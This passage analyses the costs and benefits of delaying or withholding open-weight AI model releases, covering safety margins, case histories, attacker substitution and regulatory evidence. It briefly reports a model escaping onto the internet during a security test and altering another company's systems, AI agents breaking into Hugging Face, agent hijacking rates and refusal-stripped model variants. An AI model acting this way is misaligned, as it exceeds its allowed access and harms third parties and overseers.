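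As a rough estimate, suppose a new model would add $2 billion a year to its developer's revenue, half of which would pay for computation. A two-month delay would then cost about $167 million. If those two months were certain to settle whether the model was dangerous, the formula for waiting would justify a delay for models up to 12.1 points below the red line. The 2026 classifiers, which cost $10 million in the earlier example, were justified up to 17.9 points below it. For models between about 12 and 18 points below the line, these estimates therefore justify classifiers but not a delay.

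The true cost could be lower, because some customers would buy the model two months later. It could also be much higher if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime and kept the customers it won. In that case the developer bears the full cost of the delay, while anyone who wanted to misuse its model can get much the same thing from the competitor.

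## Case histories of delayed and withheld open-weight releases

A developer that holds back a closed model can sell it later or offer it behind a filter in the meantime. Developers of open-weight models mostly lack these options, so a safety margin on a capability threshold mainly leads them to delay or withhold the weights. Developers have seldom done either for stated safety reasons, so estimating the losses from over-inclusion requires both the few known cases and calculations of what users and attackers would do without the weights.

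### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, to do more safety testing. The company relied on the worst-case fine-tuning that Wallace and colleagues describe when deciding whether to publish the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI did not find it "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, whether open or closed. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, two days before GPT-5.

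Counting from 1 July, the delay lasted at most about five weeks. OpenAI also used the time to learn something, which is when the decision model favours waiting. It justified the release on the grounds that the fine-tuned model stayed below its "High" threshold and added little to what people could already get. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, attributes the approval partly to gpt-oss trailing closed frontier models, including GPT-5.

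Özcan and colleagues object that the relative part of OpenAI's test uses a baseline that keeps changing, and that OpenAI applied its own framework with no outside oversight. They also report hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, altered so that they no longer refuse requests. OpenAI's test had assumed this would happen, so these versions aren't evidence that the decision was wrong. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, so keeping gpt-oss closed would have denied attackers very little.

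### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a release policy in December 2026. According to the summary in IT之家's 3 December news report, *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other developers' models.

| Tier | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None of the special steps below |
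| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Analysis against the red lines, strict mitigations, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider releasing in stages |
| L3 | At or above the world frontier | Analysis against the red lines, plus a documented and sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

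According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek classifies a model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also judges downloadable models separately from those it offers through its website. But nobody can publish only the harmless part of a model's weights, so the area with the strictest tier determines whether DeepSeek releases them. A model at the world frontier in hacking but far behind in biology would be subject to the L3 condition.

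The tier determines whether DeepSeek has to show that a model is safe, and the margin determines how far below the red line the model must be. If the strongest open-weight model scores 80, the world frontier is at 90 and the red line is at 100, a DeepSeek model that scores 92 is in L3, and the company has to show that 92 is far enough below 100. If the world frontier were only at 60, a model scoring 61 would also be in L3, but showing that it was safe would be easy. Over-inclusion by the tier alone therefore means some extra paperwork for DeepSeek, while over-inclusion by the margin keeps the model from the public.

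The comparison can also let a dangerous model through. If another developer publishes a model that scores 102, a DeepSeek model that scores 101 drops into L1 and skips the red-line analysis, even though it is over the line. DeepSeek could reply that the release would add almost no risk, which is the reasoning behind the EU code's exemption from security duties. The slippery slope that Raman and colleagues describe applies less strongly here, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than one already available and can't raise the baseline. Only L2 and L3 releases can raise it, and those require analysis.

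L3 may seldom apply for now, because leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months and a new DeepSeek flagship would usually be in L2. The policy would then delay users' access only for as long as the tests and approval take. As summarized by TechNode and IT之家, the policy, like the EU code, gives no number for a "sufficient" margin, and the record that justifies one is internal. Neither summary mentions fine-tuning a model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If DeepSeek only removes the guardrails before testing a model, its scores will probably understate what a determined user could get from it, and DeepSeek would need a wider margin than OpenAI to be equally safe. Neither outlet names a model that DeepSeek has held back under the policy.

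### Who else has held weights back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse, such as misleading news articles. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In August two recent Brown University graduates published a model they had trained themselves that was the same size as the full GPT-2, so the last part of the nine-month delay did little to protect the public.

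Meta's case is less clear. According to AI Frontiers, in 2025 Meta delayed the release of Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models in future. That statement concerned models Meta had not yet built, and AI Frontiers mentions no test result or threshold behind it. A year later Meta was selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2.

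In early 2026 Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own servers, probably for commercial reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Alibaba is a large cloud provider with the capacity to serve users and other services to sell them. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top models and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them. American developers also keep their older models closed, partly because they fear that competitors will train new models on the models' answers, known as distillation.

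Thinking Machines Lab has published a plan for staged release. According to SmarterX, the lab first offers a model on monitored servers, then widens access towards a full download only as the evidence supports it. Monitoring shows how people actually try to misuse a model, which laboratory tests can only approximate. Staged release also gives harmless users most of the model's value during the wait, except those who need to run it on their own machines.

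No clear case has come to light of a developer that finished a model intended for open-weight release, found that it crossed a capability threshold, and kept it closed for that reason. Wide safety margins may still have deprived users of open-weight models, because a developer that expects a model to cross a threshold can decide early to keep it closed, which leaves no cancelled release to count.

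Government rules could produce clearer cases. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than the range of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is downloadable, so this limit would fall near the boundary between DeepSeek's L1 and L2. Above that boundary, DeepSeek requires analysis and approval rather than the ban Lambert feared.

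### Pricing a delayed release

People who argue for open weights usually cite how widely developers use them. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a memo from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. AI Frontiers gave a higher figure, 160,000, a year earlier, so the two counts probably followed different rules. Neither count measures value, since a derived model may have many users or none.

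One way to get a monetary value is to compare prices. Hindustan Times' *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion piece, reports that GLM-5.2 sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, at one-sixth of Anthropic's price. If users spend $20 million a month on an open-weight model at that discount, the same use would cost $120 million at the closed price, a saving of $100 million a month. This estimate overstates the saving, because many users would buy less at six times the price, and it omits the benefits of running a model on one's own machines, such as privacy and the freedom to modify it.

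The alternative is to estimate the cost of rebuilding the model. That measures the developer's spending, which may be far above or below what users gain.

Neither method gives the loss from a withheld release. Both compare a world that has the open-weight model with a world where users must buy a closed one or build their own. When a developer holds back one release, the other open-weight models are still there, and many users will get most of what they wanted from the next-best one. The loss is therefore:

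loss = monthly value × months of delay × share of value not recovered from the next-best open model

Suppose a model would be worth $100 million a month to its users and the developer delays it by four months. The loss is $80 million (100 × 4 × 0.2) if users recover 80% of the value from another open model, and $280 million if they recover 30%. At the same monthly value and recovery rates, the five-week gpt-oss delay would have cost users $23 million or $80 million, respectively.

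The share recovered will usually rise during the delay, as other developers publish better models. Suppose it starts at 30% and climbs steadily to 100% over six months. A four-month delay then costs $187 million, and never publishing the model costs $210 million. Most of the loss comes early, so a long delay costs almost as much as never publishing. Waiting for a retest therefore makes sense only if the retest has at least an 89% chance (187/210) of settling the matter, compared with 20% in the earlier decision model. In a fast-moving field, a developer should delay only if it can test quickly.

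Only one of the formula's three inputs, the number of months, is easy to observe. There is some evidence on the share recovered. After the government's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, GLM-5.2 launched and overtook Anthropic's models in usage on OpenRouter. Developers can evidently change models within days or weeks, but GLM-5.2 was also new and cheap and might have gained many of these users anyway. Usage figures also don't measure how much worse the replacement was for people with difficult work.

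### Attackers substitute too

Attackers can also use the next-best model. If it can do the same damage, keeping the new one closed prevents almost no harm. Substitution therefore reduces both the losses and the benefits from withholding a release, and its effect on the decision depends on which it reduces more.

This example uses the same four-month delay. It assumes that a retest is certain to show whether the model is dangerous, and that the developer's publishing a dangerous model when no comparable one is available causes a loss of $2 billion. The cutoff and the margin follow from the same formula and bell curve as before.

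| Next-best open model | Value users recover | Harm attackers could do anyway | Loss to users | Harm averted | Cutoff | Margin (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far behind | 30% | 0% | $280 million | $2 billion | 12% | 10.8 |
| Close behind, below the red line | 80% | 0% | $80 million | $2 billion | 4% | 13.8 |
| Close behind, above the red line | 80% | 95% | $80 million | $100 million | 44% | 5.7 |

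Withholding is most attractive when the next-best model is good enough for ordinary work but can't do the dangerous task. This may be fairly common, since summarising documents or writing routine software takes different skills from troubleshooting a virus culture. Withholding is least attractive when the alternative has already crossed the red line. If both groups recovered the same share, say 80%, the loss would be $80 million and the harm averted $400 million. The cutoff would be 17%, the same as with no substitute at all.

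Gpt-oss was probably closest to the last row, at least in biology, where open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on the tacit-knowledge test. With five weeks' delay, 80% recovered and $100 million of harm averted, the cutoff is 19%, so the delay was worthwhile only if OpenAI thought the model was at least that likely to be dangerous. But OpenAI also learned how to run a worst-case test, which it can use again on a model that no open model matches.

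A developer with no equal today will probably have one soon. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The Manhattan Institute gives the AI Security Institute's 2025 figure as six to ten months. Özcan and colleagues put the lag in overall performance at about 15%, which is hard to convert into months.

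If the trend holds, other open-weight models would match an open-weight release at the closed frontier in roughly four to seven months, so withholding the release would postpone the harm by only that long. If a dangerous model would cause its $2 billion of harm evenly over two years, a four-month delay averts $333 million and a seven-month delay averts $583 million. With a loss to users of $80 million, the cutoff rises from 4% to between 12% and 19%. A shrinking gap weakens the case for a wide margin even if the danger stays the same.

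This counts a delay as preventing harm only while it lasts, which undervalues the delay if defenders use the time well, for example by patching software that the new model would have attacked. Four months helps much less against a pathogen, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer.

Chinese models may also trail the top American ones by more on hacking than on ordinary work. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, says the model beat leading closed models in some categories, including rebuilding software projects from scratch. Webster cites an analysis by the US and UK governments that rated the hacking skills of recent top Chinese models significantly behind those of the top American ones. A vendor's chosen comparisons deserve less weight than a government test, but both claims could be true. If they are, ordinary users can replace more of a withheld American model with Kimi K3 than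 attackers can, and a rule that held back that stronger model would be closer to the middle row of the table.

### When the substitute is Chinese

Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable open-weight systems. Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has joined them, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. A single company that delays or withholds a release therefore does little to reduce the supply of capable open-weight models.

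The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. On OpenRouter, Chinese developers' share of weekly use had passed 45% by April 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so this figure probably overstates Chinese developers' share of all AI use.

These shares matter because a rule can bind some developers without binding the whole market. If a US rule stops American companies from publishing models inside a wide margin, it directly affects about a third of downloads, and both users and attackers can turn to Chinese models. If the best Chinese model is over the red line, the last row of the table applies, with a cutoff of 44%. If it isn't, the rule does more good, at least until a Chinese developer catches up.

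If the rule also forbade American platforms and businesses to host or use Chinese models that fall inside the margin, it would cover the sources of 77.5% of downloads. Ordinary users would lose their best substitutes and might recover only 30% of the value. But an attacker abroad could still get the Chinese weights. With 95% of the harm possible anyway, the cutoff rises to 74%, so only models that are probably dangerous would be worth delaying.

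Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same point about a ban on Chinese models, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disagrees that attackers could easily get round a ban, because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented American servers, and US law can reach both. If he is right and a ban cut the share of harm attackers could still do from 95% to 50%, the cutoff would fall from 74% to 22%. The argument for a market-wide rule depends almost entirely on that share, which nobody has measured.

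A rule that covered only European developers would affect few releases, because models from outside the United States and China account for at most 22.5% of downloads. The AI Act also covers foreign developers on paper, since it applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market. But those developers can publish elsewhere, and a European attacker can download a model from a foreign site as quickly as anyone else.

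Substitution can also leave harmless users with a less secure product. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that attackers could hijack agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The figures come from the Manhattan Institute, which wants American companies to publish more weights, but CAISI ran the tests. A rule that kept gpt-oss off the market would have pushed some of its users towards agents that were easier to hijack. The delay formula doesn't count this loss unless the share recovered allows for it.

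Chinese restrictions on open releases could change this trade-off. Webster thinks Chinese officials will impose them only if the security risks they can't mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of open releases. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that AI had helped make a new pathogen, might persuade them. Because Chinese models follow American ones by about six months, officials may expect to see trouble in America first and still have time to block the next Chinese release. If they blocked such releases, both users and attackers would lose their best substitutes, so a wide American or European safety margin would prevent more harm but also deprive users of more. DeepSeek's policy could have a similar effect on a smaller scale once its models reach the frontier.

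### The dispute of summer 2026

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, and some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories. The letter had 77 signatories three days later, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and more than 270 within two weeks.

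The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition between the companies that host a model lowers prices, and suppliers can't lock in customers who control their own copy. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control after release, but they ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter contains no estimate of what a restriction would cost. It also doesn't specify which weights are safe to publish, an omission the Hindustan Times piece criticizes.

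Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The letter and the reply differ most on whether openness favours defenders. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses, and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is a good example. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei expects the opposite in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines showed. Both could be right about their own subjects, which would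 favour a wide margin for biology and a narrow one for hacking. However, a developer can't release a model's hacking capabilities separately from the rest of the model.

Each side has money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to everyone who hosts an open model. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Cui Bono*, Amodei's chip and distillation proposals would protect a closed developer's investment in training. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others suspect safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition but said this had never been his goal. OpenAI signed the open letter within days, so a developer of closed models can evidently oppose a ban and still want closer scrutiny.

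Even if a testing requirement added several million dollars for worst-case fine-tuning, that would be small compared with the $80 million to $280 million that users lose from a four-month delay in the example. How a model with an uncertain test result is treated matters more, and commentators disagree about that.

The AI Frontiers commentary favours release by default. It argues that governments should restrict an open model only when they have sufficiently strong evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Other defences remain, such as controls on the ingredients of weapons. The commentary says that making developers liable for what others do with a model burdens open developers more, because they have no control after release. It also argues that if capable models stay behind paywalls, businesses and public agencies will depend on a few large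 suppliers. It still allows for mandatory outside evaluations and a documented release decision.

This amounts to a guard band above the red line, like the margin police allow over the speed limit before issuing a ticket. If "confident" meant 95% sure, the rule would treat burdening a harmless model as 19 times as bad as missing a dangerous one. Low confidence alone doesn't justify that weighting. A regulator who thinks the chance of danger is somewhere between 0% and 20%, with no reason to favour either end, should act as if it were about 10%, and should consider a retest if one could narrow the range. The commentary also rests on a judgment from August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents ran on closed models, but the Institute estimates that open models would match their hacking skills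 in months.

MacCarthy wants the government to review open-weight models the same way as closed ones and to ban those that fail. The Trump administration's voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. Forkast describes that review as 30 days of early access for CAISI, which tests the models' hacking skills. MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in exempting Muse Spark 1.2 from the same tests because Meta plans to publish its weights.

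A review can test what an open model is able to do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss. This is a stronger answer than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can strip them out in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. In the example, adding a 30-day review to every open release would cost users $20 million to $70 million each time, or less if the review overlapped with the developer's own preparations.

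American developers are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In a Manhattan Institute memo, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting it to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. American releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them. *Position* (2025), an earlier paper, contains a more modest proposal to require developers to publish small "analog" versions of frontier models after a set lag, partly so that outsiders can do safety research.

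A schedule would make delay less harmful, because a business that knows a model is coming in March can wait for it instead of building on something else. But the schedule is less dependable if an evaluation can stop a release, especially when the safety margin is wide. The models must also be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and according to the memo, the range that meets both conditions may be narrow. If the best Chinese model scores 80 and the red line is 100, a 15-point margin lets American developers publish stronger models that score from 81 to 84, but a 25-point margin blocks any model that could compete. Once a Chinese model reaches 85, even the 15-point margin blocks every American model that could match it.

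## Evidence on smaller developers from earlier regulation and current exemptions

Compliance is largely a fixed cost, because an evaluation costs roughly the same whoever orders it. It therefore takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. The Future Society estimates the cost at €1.41 million for a very large model. A developer that releases one such model a year would spend 0.007% of its revenue on compliance if it earns €20 billion, 0.28% if it earns €500 million, and 28% if it earns €5 million.

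Few firms with €5 million in revenue can train a dangerous model today, but reaching a given test score gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. If the cost halved every year, a model that costs $100 million now would cost about $3 million in five years. A fixed capability threshold therefore covers smaller and smaller firms over time, and a wide safety margin covers them sooner. If small developers' best models gain 10 points a year, a 15-point margin brings them under the threshold's rules 18 months before their scores reach the red line, and a 25-point margin does so 30 months before.

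A small developer may also respond to a new cost by dropping its model, and then society loses the model's whole value instead of the price of a test. Suppose testing costs $1 million, the developer expected to earn $500,000, and users would have gained $19.5 million. The developer drops the model, so *C* is $20 million. With the earlier inputs, the right margin narrows from 21.5 points to 16.7. This result supports a somewhat narrower margin for small developers but nothing close to a full exemption, because a dangerous model does the same harm regardless of what its developer earns.

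How often firms give up is an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from other industries.

### Apps after the EU's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, and fines can reach 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or 32%, between late 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The researchers attribute both declines to the GDPR.

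The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the lost apps likely included some that would have succeeded. If developers could predict success, they would have dropped the least promising apps first, and the number of successful apps would have barely changed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

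University of Oxford researchers argue in a 2022 reply that Google caused most of the exits. Google announced in December 2017 that apps must support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large clean-up of outdated apps in ten years. On 29 March, nearly two months before the law took effect, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no sudden drop. It lost about 8% of its apps before the law and 10% in the quarters after it.

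The criticism largely refutes the figure for exits, but the figure for new apps is harder to dismiss. The Oxford researchers suggest that Google's stricter review and new search methods discouraged new apps, yet the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half. But on both stores, the fall began before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think that developers were anticipating the law, but a maturing app market would produce the same pattern. The law covers developers worldwide, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. If the law caused only half of the fall, the loss to users would be roughly half as large.

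In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues also asked 650 German app developers how the law had affected them. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures probably understate the effect, because only developers still in business could answer. The survey is the most direct evidence that the law caused some of the losses.

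*Privacy and Market Concentration* covers more than 27,000 leading websites and the companies that supply them with advertising, analytics and similar tools. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. In their 2020 slides on the same research, *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg suggest two reasons, of which only the first is a cost of regulation. Larger suppliers have more resources for compliance, and customers may prefer them because their products are better. According to Janßen and colleagues, the fall in the use of suppliers was temporary.

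The effects found in both studies are probably larger than those a capability margin would have on small AI developers. The GDPR imposed duties on every app that handled personal data and reduced revenue from targeted advertising. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on ads reported lower revenue. A capability margin affects only models that score inside it, and reporting duties don't reduce what a model can earn.

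The finding that success is unpredictable applies better to AI. If nobody can tell which small AI developers will succeed, a rule that deters a tenth of them prevents about a tenth of the future successes.

### Firms that stay below a threshold

Firms may stay small to avoid a rule that applies only above a certain size. American securities law offers a good test because many of its disclosure and governance rules begin when a company's public float, the value of the shares that outside investors can trade, passes a threshold. A company just below a threshold can hold its float down, for instance by borrowing instead of issuing shares. As Columbia Business School explains, if a rule is costly, more companies should be "bunched" just under its threshold than in the years before the rule. What they give up to stay there indicates how much they think the rule would cost them.

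*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significant bunching of companies just below three regulatory thresholds. An earlier version estimated that various disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed American company a total of 4.1% of its market value.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examines the $75 million threshold and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that tightened corporate accounting rules, and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Bunching just below the threshold was undetectable from 1993 to 2002, modest from 2003 to 2009 and almost absent from 2010 to 2015. Its near-absence after 2009 doesn't prove that the rules were cheap, since nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold down its float. But companies that found the rules very expensive would have had a strong reason to keep trying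 to stay below the threshold.

Even at the higher estimate, regulatory costs have a limited effect on the number of firms. Ewens and colleagues found that these costs explain only a small fraction of the decline in listed companies. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they write that the costs mainly affect whether a private company goes public, probably because some are upfront and irreversible. A company that has already paid them saves little by delisting. If the same is true in AI, counting developers that quit the market would miss most of the damage, because it would leave out those deterred from entering.

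These rules resemble the reporting duties for AI developers more closely than the GDPR does, but the 4.1% figure doesn't apply to AI start-ups. A start-up's market value can be high relative to its staff and paperwork, so the same fixed cost would be a much smaller share of that value.

The threshold in California's AI law, $500 million in annual revenue, also gives few developers a reason to bunch just below it. Suppose that crossing it adds $3 million a year in compliance costs and that a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Turning away $15 million in sales would cost the developer $3 million in profit, so only one with revenue between $500 million and $515 million would gain by staying under. There may be no such developer in a given year. By contrast, a developer can easily stay under a capability threshold by testing weakly, without losing any sales.

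### What a delay cost telephone customers

A small developer with only one model to sell suffers more from a delay than a large one, which can keep selling its older models. But customers lose too, and Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, devised a way to estimate how much. He treats a service that nobody can buy as if its price were so high that demand is zero. The value of introducing it is what customers gain when the price falls from that level to the actual one. In the simplest version of his formula:

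consumer surplus per year = yearly spending on the service / (*e* − 1)

Here *e* is the price elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%.

Hausman's main example is voice mail from local telephone companies. AT&T proposed it in the late 1970s, but American regulators delayed the service and then refused permission. After they relented in 1986, a court decree blocked it until 1988. Hausman estimated *e* from prices and subscriptions in 18 states between 1991 and 1994 and got 1.61. He concluded that the service was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers by 1994, so a delay of about ten years had cost them billions. For mobile phones, he put the total cost of regulatory delay at close to $100 billion.

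The estimated surplus depends heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of 1.61 gives a surplus of about 1.6 times spending. Raising the elasticity by one standard error (0.52) reduces the surplus to 0.9 times spending, while lowering it by the same amount increases the surplus to nearly 12 times spending. At an elasticity of 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite surplus. Hausman's simpler statistical method produced an elasticity of 0.82, which he rejected because prices and demand influence each other. The result depends on what customers would have paid at prices far above any they faced, and no data can settle that.

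The method still provides a check on the earlier estimate for open-weight models. That example took a model on which users spend $20 million a month and valued it at $100 million a month by comparing its price with a closed model's. Hausman's formula gives $33 million a month with the voice-mail elasticity, and about $7 million if customers are much more sensitive to price (an elasticity of 4), which is plausible when many similar models are available. The demand curve already reflects those alternatives, so these figures need no further allowance for substitution. A four-month delay would then cost users between $27 million and $132 million, compared with $80 million to $280 million in the earlier estimate.

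*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* compares telephone services in Indiana before and after the state replaced rate-of-return regulation, which limits a utility's profits, with lighter regulation. After the change, the telephone company created services three times as fast, and expected approval delays almost disappeared. The evidence comes from one state, and the company might have sped up anyway because technology was changing quickly.

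Neither telecoms study includes a benefit from delay comparable to preventing a catastrophe. Hausman notes that competitors had a financial interest in stopping new services. A delayed AI model may be dangerous, so his figures can help estimate *C* but can't show whether delaying the model was worthwhile.

### Who is exempt now

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places lighter duties on smaller developers. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law counts a developer above its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations as "large" if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

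| Duty under SB 53 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework with capability thresholds and safeguards | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and outside testing | No | Yes |
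| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a smaller developer's report on a new model could fit on one page. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* (2025). The law doesn't set a capability margin. Large developers choose their own thresholds, and smaller ones don't have to define any.

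Illinois draws a similar line. The EU's Code of Practice lets small and mid-sized firms comply in simpler ways and relieves them of some reporting. These provisions remove most of the burden that the GDPR evidence would suggest, as long as the heavier duties stay tied to size.

### Developers between the lines

Few developers are likely to stay above California's compute threshold and below its revenue threshold for long. The Future Society's figures imply an investment of about €2 billion for a model at 10²⁶ operations, which a firm with little revenue can make only with outside funding. If a larger parent company provides the money, its revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. The remaining firms are mostly young, well-funded laboratories with few sales so far. Applying a capability margin to them would add perhaps a few million dollars of testing to an investment hundreds of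 times larger.

Efficient developers below 10²⁶ operations are more exposed to rules based only on capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming and almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI is not a small company, but a small company could use similar methods. SB 53 does not cover such models, but a capability-only rule would cover them as soon as they scored inside the safety margin, whatever they cost to train.

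The same applies to firms that fine-tune other developers' models. SB 53 counts the computation used for fine-tuning as well as for the original training. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than the threshold amount, so a start-up that uses a little computation to adapt someone else's large model appears not to be covered. Under a pure capability rule, that start-up could have to pay for a million-dollar evaluation of a model that cost it a few thousand dollars to adapt.

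A standard margin would also be too wide for many of these adapted models. Suppose an open-weight model scores 82 and has an elicitation gap of 8 points, so its full capability is 90. A drug-discovery firm fine-tunes it for biology and raises its score to 88, leaving a gap of only 2 points. A 15-point margin still catches the model because it allows for a gap that is now mostly closed. The firm would be over-included because it did the elicitation that the original developer should have done. A narrower margin for models already fine-tuned on the relevant skill would fix this, although a developer could abuse it by fine-tuning badly.

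According to Bloomberg Government, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that compute thresholds could mislabel harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks. A capability test would reduce both errors, but it would also cover the small firms that a compute threshold leaves out.

The app, website and stock-market studies cover no AI developers, so they don't show how many have left a market, stayed below a threshold or dropped a release because of a safety rule. The German survey's questions would suit AI developers well, but to measure over-inclusion, a survey would also have to ask what a dropped model had scored and reach firms that had closed. California could ask such questions during the annual reviews that SB 53 requires from 2027. In these reviews, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of a frontier model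 and a large developer still fit, taking input from industry, academics and the open-source community.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026), Niels Provos, who develops open-source security software, argues that large AI companies can benefit from rules that look costly to them. He points out that Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators. If the law required all this before a model's release, competitors would have to pay for it too, and customers would pay more when cheaper substitutes were delayed or excluded. He cites the price of GLM-5.2, which is $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $10 and $50.

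He criticizes a framework that Anthropic has proposed for federal law. By his account, it would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Courts could fine them and, in extreme cases, restrict their models.

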